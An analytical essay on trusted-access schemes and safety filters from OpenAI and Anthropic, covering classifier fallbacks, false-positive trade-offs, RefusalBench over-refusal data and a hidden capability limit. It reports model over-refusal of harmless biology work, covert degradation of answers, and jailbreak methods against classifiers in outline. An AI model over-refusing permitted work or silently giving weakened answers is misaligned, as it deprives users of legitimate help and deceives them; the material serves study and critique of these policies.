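An administrator at the engineer's firm applies once for the whole organisation and, if OpenAI approves it for Red, switches on access for her role. She can then use GPT-5.6 Cyber for the break-in and GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals. The firm can also ask for GPT-6 Cyber, but it would need a further approval and have to restrict access to internet addresses on an approved list. OpenAI approved the firm's workspace rather than the engineer, so if she resigns, she loses her access and is in the same position as the second applicant.

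The independent researcher has to do more and gets less access. According to OpenAI, he needs a paid plan, two secure sign-in methods and a physical security key, a small device that proves he is the person logging in. Then he has to pass an identity check. If OpenAI approves him, he gets Blue, which will help him read the code, judge how serious the flaw is and test a patch. But OpenAI reserves authorised break-ins for Red, so he may be unable to do the break-in test the hospital asked for. The engineer has no more right to attack the system than he does, but she gets more access because a company backs her.

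The student may be unable to apply, because OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. If her country is included, she must be at least 18 and meet the same requirements as the independent researcher. A subscription and a security key also cost her a larger share of her income. Her student card may not help. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical, government-issued photo ID and excludes student IDs and employee badges. Her best chance may be for her university to apply. OpenAI's biology scheme lists supervised scientific education among its approved uses.

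### Approved, but unable to start

Even with a university's approval, a student may not get a working account. Lavinda examined ten programmes that give researchers AI models or computing power, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Most offer free seats or credits rather than looser safeguards, but what happens after an award matters in either case. Nine of the ten stated who could apply. Six didn't state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of whether anyone used it or what came of it. In eight or nine, depending on which of two AI-assisted readings is used, the published terms didn't establish that a researcher with an award could start the intended work without further action by their institution. That count includes unclear cases as well as confirmed obstacles. Lavinda had expected to find many hidden entry requirements but found only three.

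Lavinda calls the distance between an award and permission to use it the "authorization gap". In Lavinda's own case, a provider had awarded the research team a workspace with 25 seats. Under university policy, staff were to consult the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools, so Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data. The system automatically issued a ticket, but eighteen days later nobody had approved the request, refused it or asked for more information.

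This was one request at one university, and an answer may have come later. But the problem is likely to be worse at institutions that have never handled such a request, because the first researcher to ask has to find out who can decide, sometimes while the award is already running. A university with a contract and a review office can approve a request quickly. Researchers with equal awards can therefore end up with unequal access, and a provider that counts only approvals won't notice. Lavinda proposes that programmes also record how many awards lead to any use and how long that takes.

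Security schemes can have the same gap. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default even after it approves an organisation. An administrator has to turn it on for particular people or projects, and in some of OpenAI's tools the user must then switch it on before sending a request. These steps stop a company from accidentally giving every employee an exploit-writing tool, but they also mean that an approved hospital with no spare IT staff may keep getting refusals.

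### Better than refusing everyone

Trusted access helps the people it admits. Judging by the company's test, the engineer would get almost none of her advanced work done with OpenAI's models if the standard safeguards applied to everyone. If OpenAI dropped those safeguards for everyone, attackers would get the same help she does. Checking identity is one of the few ways to improve on both policies, because it adds information that the wording of a request can't supply. It also lets the provider cut off members who break the rules and makes it harder for them to return under another name.

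How much harm the scheme prevents is less clear, since attackers can use other models. OpenAI's systems often blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from answering Yang and colleagues' high-risk questions, while Qwen3-Next, a Chinese model that anyone can download, tended to comply. OpenAI predicted in February that many models with strong security skills, including some with open weights, would soon be widely available. The checks therefore protect the public most when the model behind them is well ahead of the alternatives, which is a reason to check users of GPT-6 Cyber more closely than users of older models, as OpenAI's tiers roughly do.

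### Identity data and appeals

Members give up some privacy. Anthropic checks identity documents through an outside company, Persona, and may ask for a live selfie. It says it uses the data only to confirm who someone is. But a provider can link a verified name to what that person asks. In July, Anthropic required members of its Cyber Verification Program to let it retain their data, and OpenAI had already warned that its more permissive models might not be available to customers who wanted none of their data retained. A provider that keeps this data has a record of which weaknesses particular defenders are studying, which would be very useful to a spy or a thief. Someone who investigates a government's spyware may reasonably decide the risk is too great.

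People whom OpenAI turns away have little recourse. Some can try the identity check again, but OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. An applicant can't tell whether the cause was a blurred photograph, a wrong entry in a database or a judgement about them. People who have already been admitted can also lose access. After fixing a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual members, apologised and invited them to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of getting back in. Organisations have weak protection too, because the biology terms allow OpenAI to suspend a customer at its sole discretion and without a refund.

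Both companies do more for approved users whose requests they block by mistake. OpenAI asks them to contact support, and Anthropic (2026) told one customer that its team would review any suspected false positive submitted through a form. An approved user can therefore challenge a blocked request, but an applicant OpenAI has rejected can't get a human to reconsider. That seems backwards, because a blocked request wastes someone's afternoon, while a rejection can keep them out of a whole line of work. Some secrecy about the checks is justified, since a full explanation would show impostors what to fix, but a human review that gave only a general reason would reveal much less.

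Automated criteria were meant to avoid arbitrary decisions, and they do prevent some kinds of favouritism. But objective rules can still exclude people for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they are, such as where they live or whether they have an employer. OpenAI said in June that frontier defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". Its largest effort to spread them is *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. This will help a water company that can't afford the models, but it doesn't give someone who works alone access to Red.

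### Vetted users who turn malicious

An identity check only confirms who someone is, so a criminal who has never been caught can pass it. A trusted employee may also turn against an employer, or an outsider may take over an approved account. OpenAI's security keys protect fairly well against account theft, because nobody can copy the secret stored on the device. Providers also keep some safeguards in place to limit what dishonest members can do. In May, OpenAI still blocked credential theft and malware deployment for people with trusted access, and Anthropic refuses to help any member develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

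A member who has given a real name may also fear prosecution, which should deter an engineer with a career to lose much more than a hacker who works for his own government. In biology, punishment after the harm is done helps little, and colleagues can notice things that a provider cannot, so OpenAI's demand for insider controls makes sense.

The risk of admitting someone malicious grows with membership. If one approved person in 5,000 is malicious, a scheme with 50 members probably has none, while a scheme with 10,000 has about two. OpenAI therefore can't admit thousands of defenders and expect all of them to be honest. Admitting two malicious people along with 9,998 honest ones may be acceptable if the worst the two can do is break into a company, but it would be terrible if they could start a pandemic. This is the best argument for having several tiers, with easy entry to the lower ones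 and few people at the top.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would extend this idea to all AI systems. They propose three tiers of access. People could use deliberately limited models anonymously for learning. Access for research and development would require registration and identity checks. Frontier models would be open only to vetted organisations for vetted purposes, with all use recorded. A system would go into the highest tier indicated by any of four criteria: its capability, how independently it acts, the stakes in its field, and its intended use and safety record. Toh and Jain would have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign the tiers instead of developers, who do so now.

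This would move the decision from the companies that sell the product to a public body, which could be required to give reasons and hear appeals. But the body would take time to set up, and governments also favour some applicants over others. Independent researchers might get a fairer hearing, but they would still need an organisation's backing to use the strongest models.

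## Fable 5's filters on biology and security questions

Anthropic could vet a limited number of organisations for Mythos 5, but it wanted to sell the same model to everyone. So when it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it checked what people asked instead of who they were, and had a weaker model answer questions that seemed dangerous.

### How a request reaches the weaker model

The classifiers check each request as it arrives and the answer as Fable 5 writes it. They also check everything else the model reads, including uploaded files, web search results and saved memories, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

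Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds the biology classifier. Staff write a set of rules, called a constitution, for what to allow and block. They create training examples from the rules, train the classifier on them and check that it still catches harmful requests. It must also recognize disguised ones.

Anthropic placed security questions on a scale from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. At launch, the classifier blocked harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, which defenders also need to do. It also blocked a wide safety margin of requests that were probably harmless. This margin makes many jailbreaks less useful, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier may only get an answer to a question in the margin, which is unlikely to help with an attack.

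When Fable 5's filters block a request, an Opus model answers it in the same conversation. Blocked biology and chemistry questions now go to Opus 5 rather than the older Opus 4.8. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and even then the classifier may flag it again if it still contains the original question. Users can turn this fallback off, in which case a block pauses the conversation. Developers who connect their own software to Fable have to set up the fallback themselves, or their program gets no answer to a blocked request.

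Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal from Fable. That is true for most questions, but Opus has its own safeguards and may also refuse.

The company mainly tested whether attackers could get past the filters. Outside hackers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Another outside tester asked Fable 5 for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences. The model did not comply with any of these single requests, even when the tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

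### Why most blocked requests are harmless

A filter can be very accurate and still block far more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmless requests are so much more common. Suppose that users send one million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that the filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones. These numbers are illustrative, not Anthropic's. The filter would block 99 harmful requests and 49,995 harmless ones, or about 505 harmless requests for each harmful one.

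The ratio depends mostly on the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks:

| False positive rate | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless blocks per harmful request stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 505 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 101 |
| 0.75% | 7,499 | 76 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 |

Catching more attackers barely changes the ratio of harmless to harmful requests blocked. If 100 of a million requests were harmful, a filter that caught all 100 but also blocked 5% of the harmless ones would block about 500 harmless requests for each harmful one. If only 10 were harmful, the ratio would be about 5,000 to one.

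A filter can be worth using even if it blocks 505 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. Suppose it stops 99 harmful requests, and each false block wastes $5 worth of the user's time, or about $250,000 in total. If each harmful request had a one in a million chance of leading to a pandemic that did $1 trillion of damage, the filter would prevent $99 million of damage on average. If each instead had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a $1 million theft, it would prevent only $99,000 on average, less than the value of the time wasted. Error rates that are reasonable for questions about viruses can therefore be too high for questions about passwords.

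A filter can also be worthwhile overall but have too wide a safety margin. Suppose a narrower version would have blocked 1% of harmless requests and caught 97 harmful ones. Widening the margin until the filter blocks 5% of harmless requests stops two more harmful requests but blocks 39,996 more harmless ones. This costs users about $200,000 in both examples, and prevents $2 million of damage in the pandemic example but only $2,000 in the theft example.

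Anthropic has not published the share of harmless requests that Fable 5 blocked at launch or the number of attackers it faced. It estimated that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but this is not the share of harmless requests blocked, because a session may contain many requests and some of the blocks were correct. If every session had 20 requests and the blocks fell at random, blocking about one request in 400 would affect 5% of sessions.

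### What users lost at launch

Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate people with legitimate questions. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a news report, shows the model passing basic questions about cancer to Opus. The company replied that it had thought it necessary to be "overly conservative".

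The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the filters became a running joke, with one observer writing that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Other users complained that sessions stopped mid-task. The Interconnects newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* says the filters seemed quite sensitive and could be frustrating, but were consistent with Anthropic's views on safety. It also notes that users received a notice when they triggered a filter.

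Someone who asks about a symptom and gets an answer from Opus loses little, because Opus can handle most such questions. Professional biologists lose more. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of its own experts' drug design work about tenfold. Working alone with protein design tools, the model matched or beat skilled people, and nine of the 14 proteins it worked on yielded strong drug candidates. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a later test in which outside laboratories made and checked proteins that Mythos 5.1 had designed to attach to 12 targets. Nearly 50% of the designs worked, compared with 10–15% typically in the field. Fable users can't get this help because the filters redirect molecular design requests.

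Programmers lost some capability too. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work, Anthropic reported scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The two are the same model, so the filters probably account for most of the gap. The software developer paddo pointed out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that the test's tasks had nothing to do with hacking. A programmer can therefore get a weaker model for part of a job without asking about security.

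According to its help page, Anthropic charges for a biology request even if the classifier blocks it before Fable produces any output, and charges separately for the Opus answer. It doesn't charge for security requests blocked at that stage. Anthropic says that the charges disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards and apply to the categories with the lowest false positive rates. An attacker who sends thousands of test questions would notice the cost, but an honest biologist whose question is blocked by mistake also pays.

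### How Anthropic narrowed the filters

Anthropic made its first large correction in early August. It rewrote the biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the new version cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help health workers with more clinical questions.

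In September, Anthropic described the same improvement slightly differently, as 85% fewer interventions on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The change helped patients and students much more than researchers, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus. The company had said in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

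Filters on biology and security questions are hard to loosen because honest and dangerous work can involve the same steps. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A better classifier can correctly classify a question about a blood test as safe, but it can't determine from a question about growing a virus whether the person asking wants to make a vaccine or a weapon. For such questions, Anthropic relies on its verification programme for life scientists.

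The larger correction to the security filters came with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic said that users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer security interventions per session than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Those safeguards included the filter that the company had added in June to end the export controls, so part of the reduction may have reversed that change. Another part came from a new policy that let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 could not do. Anthropic still redirected requests to write exploits, run authorised break-in tests or search for flaws in compiled programs.

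Because the policy changed, the 60% figure is a poor measure of how much better the classifier became at telling attackers from defenders. Anthropic wrote in the Fable 5.1 system card that it had kept a wider safety margin because of the model's greater hacking ability. Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

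Blocks fell again with Fable 5.2 in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early tests. Security blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Compounding the announced reductions suggests that Fable 5.2 blocks roughly 84% fewer security requests and 91% fewer biology requests than Fable 5 did. This estimate is rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and against different starting points.

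Fable 5.2 still redirects most biology research requests, as well as requests for penetration testing and exploit writing. Users asking for help with routine security work should expect frequent fallbacks, according to Anthropic's help page. The company says the safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, but it hasn't published how many harmful requests each version catches.

### Why a raw refusal rate misleads

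A researcher can measure both kinds of error by asking a model to do the same work on harmless and dangerous subjects. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) did this for protein design in *RefusalBench*. They work at a company that uses AI for science and had noticed one provider's models refusing routine requests that another's answered well. A single refusal can stop an automated research project, because each step needs the result of the one before.

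The researchers' test has 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. Each set contains a harmless, a borderline and a dual-use version of the same task, which differ mainly in the target protein. In one set, the researchers asked for a protein that binds to one of three targets: a human receptor in the harmless version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin that the US government controls in the dual-use version. They gave every prompt to 19 models five times in May 2026, and a panel of other AI models judged the answers.

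Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model. Kimi looks like the safest model by this measure, but it refused almost everything. Weidener and colleagues therefore subtracted each model's refusal rate on harmless targets from its rate on dual-use targets. The result, called Youden's *J*, is 1 for a model that separates the two perfectly and 0 for one that treats them alike:

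| Model | Refused harmless | Refused dual-use | Youden's *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 |

Refusals on harmless targets more than doubled between Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 already refused all the dual-use prompts, so Opus 4.7 couldn't have caught any more of them. The newer model was therefore worse on the prompts tested, no matter how much weight one gives to missed attacks. Refusals also depended heavily on the task. Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict the structure of a harmless human protein, but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme from one.

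The comparison between Grok and Opus 4.6 is less clear, because *J* weights both errors equally. Opus 4.6 wrongly refused about 30 percentage points more of the harmless requests, while Grok let through 18% of the dual-use ones. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous, as in the illustrative example, Opus 4.6 would be better only if a missed dangerous request did more than about 16,600 times as much harm as a false refusal. That may well be true of a request that helps someone start a pandemic, but it seems unlikely for most requests that mention a toxin.

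Many of the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research and shouldn't count as dangerous. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin might serve as an antidote. The researchers also wrote 15 prompts that openly asked for harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96% of those but only 17% of the dual-use ones. Someone who wants AI to help with research on toxins might prefer Gemini's behaviour, though it scores badly on *J*, which counts every answer to a dual-use prompt as a mistake.

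The test also left out deliberate attempts to evade the safeguards, so it couldn't show whether a wider safety margin had made Opus 4.7 harder to jailbreak. The results predate Fable 5, so they don't measure how well its classifiers work. But if Anthropic or an outside tester applied the method to each new version and added disguised requests, it would answer the question that Anthropic's announcements leave open.

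### How much AI helps with dangerous biology

The case for such broad filters depends on whether a model makes a biological attack more likely. Two studies from February 2026 compared beginners who had AI models with beginners who had only the internet, and got very different results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory study of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could search the web but not use AI. Participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, and had to work out the methods and materials themselves. For safety, they made a virus of the kind used in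 gene therapy.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks: growing cells, copying DNA and producing the virus. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it, though chance could explain the gap. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

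AI users did get further through the tasks before they failed, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps. But the models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

Beginners did far better when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people hard questions and programming tasks in virology and other areas of biology, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests with expert scores, beginners with AI also beat experts who had only the internet.

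The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate how well the beginners did. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. Even so, a fourfold gain is too large to dismiss. About 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards, so refusals were a weak barrier in 2025.

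The two studies are consistent if AI supplies knowledge much more readily than practical skill. With AI's help, a beginner may be able to answer a virologist's exam question but still contaminate their cell cultures. That is reassuring about lone amateurs, at least with the models of mid-2025, but much less so about people who already know how to work in a laboratory, because better designs and faster troubleshooting may be what they need.

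Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It widened the filters out of concern, which it explained in June, that this might no longer be enough because well-funded attackers might seek help with risky research and the models had become better at real scientific work. The US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment supports part of this concern. Anthropic reports that the agencies believe several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

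The evidence on how much Fable 5 would help an expert comes mainly from Anthropic's own tests. In the system card, the company judged that the model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons but fell short of the threshold for new ones. It called the second judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired PhD biologists with AI experts and tested whether the model could match human specialists. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than its predecessor but still below the next level of risk.

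Outsiders can't easily check these judgements, since publishing the details could help an attacker. Anthropic has some reason to exaggerate, because calling a model dangerous makes it sound powerful. But the filters put off customers in drug development, a field the company is eager to enter, so it is unlikely to have invented the risk. The evidence reasonably supports caution about virology and the design of toxic molecules, but not blocking questions about cancer symptoms. Anthropic blocked those only because its classifier could not yet reliably tell them apart from dangerous questions.

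### Filtering now or releasing later

Anthropic defends those blocks by saying that starting with a very broad classifier let it release Fable 5 while it improved the filters. Otherwise, it says, everyone would have waited "weeks or months" for the model.

The filtered release looks good compared with that delay, since everyone would have waited at least eight weeks if Anthropic had worked on the August classifier in private. Instead, programmers, accountants and physicists got a stronger model in June. Biologists got answers from Opus, as they would have anyway, and those who disliked the interruptions and extra charges could select Opus themselves. The launch probably sped up the corrections too, because users could report real false positives and Anthropic could study them.

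A later release would have been safer in some respects. The British institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak, and more time might have revealed other weaknesses. But attackers gain little from a filter's mistakes on questions about cancer or school biology, so delaying the release to fix those mistakes would not have improved safety.

The weaker part of the defence is its assumption that Anthropic had only two options. Anthropic had been using an early version of the model since February and had said in April that it hoped to release such models widely once it had better safeguards. It could have started work sooner on the rules for medical and school questions, which its staff later needed only several weeks to rewrite. Anthropic did double the number of people working on its security safeguards, but only in the month before launch. Better preparation might have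 spared patients and students most of the trouble without delaying anyone's access.

Anthropic could also have had its access programme for biologists ready at launch. On 9 June it promised that some researchers could join within weeks. By September it had enrolled the first participants and was limiting Mythos 5.1 to US organisations. More organisations can now apply, but Fable 5.2, which came out five months after Fable 5, still redirects most professional biology questions. For biologists outside the programme, the filters have therefore caused a longer delay than the one Anthropic said it wanted to avoid.

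Such biologists can't rely on less restricted models to catch up. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6% in tests of designing new proteins that bind to a target, while Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. A cheaper line of models reached the level that Anthropic had reserved for vetted users in September. But Anthropic now filters its Opus models as well, so the public can't use Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off.

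## Providers that change or weaken a model without telling the user

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that weakened answers to people who seemed to be building rival language models. Users couldn't see this safeguard at work, though they can see when the model's biology and security filters block a request. Ten months before that launch, OpenAI had angered many ChatGPT users by removing GPT-4o, a model they relied on. It restored GPT-4o for some of them, but then began passing their more emotional messages to a different model. Both companies cited safety for at least part of what they did, but both also had interests of their own, and users had few ways to tell whether safety or those interests had decided the matter.

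### Fable 5's hidden limit

The limit covered what Anthropic called frontier LLM (large language model) development. Anthropic's examples included building the systems for a model's first and largest round of training, training one model across many computers, and designing AI chips. The company estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

According to the system card passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic would limit Fable 5 by methods such as changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote (steering vectors), or applying a small amount of extra training (parameter-efficient fine-tuning). The model would still respond, and its answer would look ordinary to the user.

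Anthropic disclosed Claude Fable's silent safeguards in a 319-page document, but its launch announcement listed only the visible filters and promised to tell users whenever one of those triggered. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after launch, called the omission "quite misleading".

Anthropic wanted to limit this work because it feared speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It said it was uncertain how severe the risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it worried about most were those most willing to break the terms. A weaker model would hold these developers back even if they did.

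Anthropic hid the limit because attackers learn from visible blocks. Someone who sees every block can reword a request until one version gets through, and software can automate this. The essay cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a technique from Britain's AI Security Institute that evolves prompts according to whether a classifier flags them. A slightly worse answer gives such software much less to learn from. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reprints an explanation in which Anthropic said that visible safeguards have to be robust, which takes time, while hidden ones can be narrower and produce very few false positives.

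The hidden limit would therefore have caught fewer honest users, but it could have done more damage to each of them. A researcher who gets a refusal can try another model, but one who gets a deliberately poor answer may build on it and waste an expensive training run before finding out. She also can't report a mistake she doesn't know about, so Anthropic would have lost the complaints that helped it narrow earlier filters. One question in the essay is why Anthropic didn't hide its security filters too, if hiding works so well. One good reason is that a false positive could then give a hospital engineer a clean report on software with many vulnerabilities.

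Hidden limits also make users distrust answers that haven't been weakened. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with rough figures. In a million requests, the hidden limit would have weakened about 300 answers. A visible limit might trigger ten times as often, affecting 3,000 requests, but those users would know and would still get an answer from Opus 4.8. If the hidden limit led people to distrust even 3% of Fable's answers, they would doubt 30,000, of which 99% had not been weakened. The 3% is a guess, but several safety researchers told the reviewer that they couldn't work out whether their projects would trigger the limit and were very hesitant to use Fable.

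### The backlash and the apology

Complaints began within hours. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that they came from both Anthropic's critics and safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had called the limit hostile, said the limit strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, said that concentrating these abilities in a few companies would slow science. Earlier in the year, developers had complained that Anthropic quietly made its coding tool worse.

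Anthropic apologised and changed its policy the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers who connected their own software would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as a result. One person who commented on the essay had already seen what looked like a false positive when Fable switched to Opus while he was checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. He thought the answer was good and said he wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice.

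The limit remained after the reversal, though it was no longer secret. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a similar classifier now also covers Opus 5.5, where it blocks work such as writing low-level software for certain AI chips. Anthropic charges for these blocked requests, as it does for blocked biology requests.

### Safety or competition

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs DeepLearning.AI, accused Anthropic of using safety arguments to hinder potential competitors. He accepted limits on hacking and biological weapons, but asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools, or Google forbidding people to use its search engine to work on a rival. He pointed out that Anthropic had benefited from open research, including the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which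 his former team at Google had published freely. The visible notices didn't satisfy him, because Anthropic still wouldn't let its best model help with this research.

Ng's comparison leaves out the danger that a rival model might help someone make a weapon, which a rival search engine is unlikely to do. If Mythos 5 is risky enough to need filters, a comparable model built with Fable's help would need them too, and its developer might not add any. Training a competing model on Claude's answers raises the same problem more directly, and Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to do this in authoritarian countries. Anthropic also told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), for *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that it didn't want foreign adversaries using Claude to improve their chips and erode an American advantage.

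These risks are plausible, but outsiders have little evidence of their size. Interconnects, whose author builds open models, complained that Anthropic had given too few facts about the copying for anyone to fully believe its account. Anthropic's own tests are fairly reassuring about acceleration. The company judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress. A smaller speed-up could still matter if a reckless developer got it. Anthropic considered the model strong enough to withhold from rivals, even though it judged that the model fell below its own threshold for automated research.

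Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast.ai, noticed another asymmetry. Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else doing the same work. He argued that if the aim was to slow AI self-improvement, the leading company should stop using the model for this research and let others use it instead. That would slow the leader but also help less careful developers catch up, which is what Anthropic fears. Anthropic's position makes sense if it really is the most careful developer, but it is a poor judge of that, especially as it had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch.

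According to the LessWrong review, there is nothing wrong with mixed motives, and a company may reasonably refuse to let its product be used to build competing products. That seems right, but a rule meant to limit competition deserves less deference than one meant to prevent catastrophe. One way to tell them apart is to check whether a careful outsider can qualify for an exemption. Anthropic's help page directs blocked security workers and life scientists to verification programmes. It lists none for people who develop language models, so a university team with excellent safeguards is in the same position as a reckless company.

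### Thirty days of stored conversations

Fable 5's mandatory data retention was disclosed, but customers who wanted the model had to accept it. Many businesses had previously used Claude under zero data retention, meaning the provider stored neither their prompts nor the answers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains why the company now wanted to keep both for 30 days. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works. Spying and extortion campaigns may also look harmless until a monitoring system compares many requests.

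Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them, but only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. Even so, Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the policy, according to CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure*.

Competition then helped business customers. On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a system that looks for patterns of misuse across requests without showing the content to OpenAI staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the data stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives a limited signal about the type of activity. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan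 with Anthropic's rule requiring data logs.

Anthropic announced something similar within two weeks. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how a business can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account and have automated warnings sent to its own staff instead of Anthropic's. More than 100 customers helped with the design, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. In the meantime, Anthropic offers eligible organisations zero retention, though *Covered Models* says the company may withdraw it. If monitoring can work without the provider holding the data, the June rule was probably stricter than safety required in the long run. Anthropic may still have needed the rule during the months it took to build the alternative.

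Individual subscribers got neither system. Anthropic described their plans as "unaffected" by the June rule, because it was already storing their conversations. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets out what they have instead:

- **A deleted chat** disappears from Anthropic's storage within 30 days.
- **A chat that the user allows Anthropic to train on** may stay in its training systems for up to five years, without the user's identity attached.
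- **A chat that automated systems flag as a violation** may stay for up to two years, and the scores that the systems gave it for up to seven.

*Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reported that from September 2025 Anthropic could train on individual users' chats unless they opted out. A person asking Fable about an illness therefore gets less confidentiality than a bank asking about its software.

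There is one good reason to treat companies and individuals differently. Anthropic's system sends warnings to the customer, which works when the customer is an honest company and the suspect is someone using a stolen password. An individual attacker would ignore warnings about himself. But OpenAI's design also sends the provider a signal that doesn't reveal the conversation, and something similar could protect individuals too. Individuals lacked the bargaining power of the quarter of the Fortune 100 that Anthropic says it consulted.

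### The removal and return of GPT-4o

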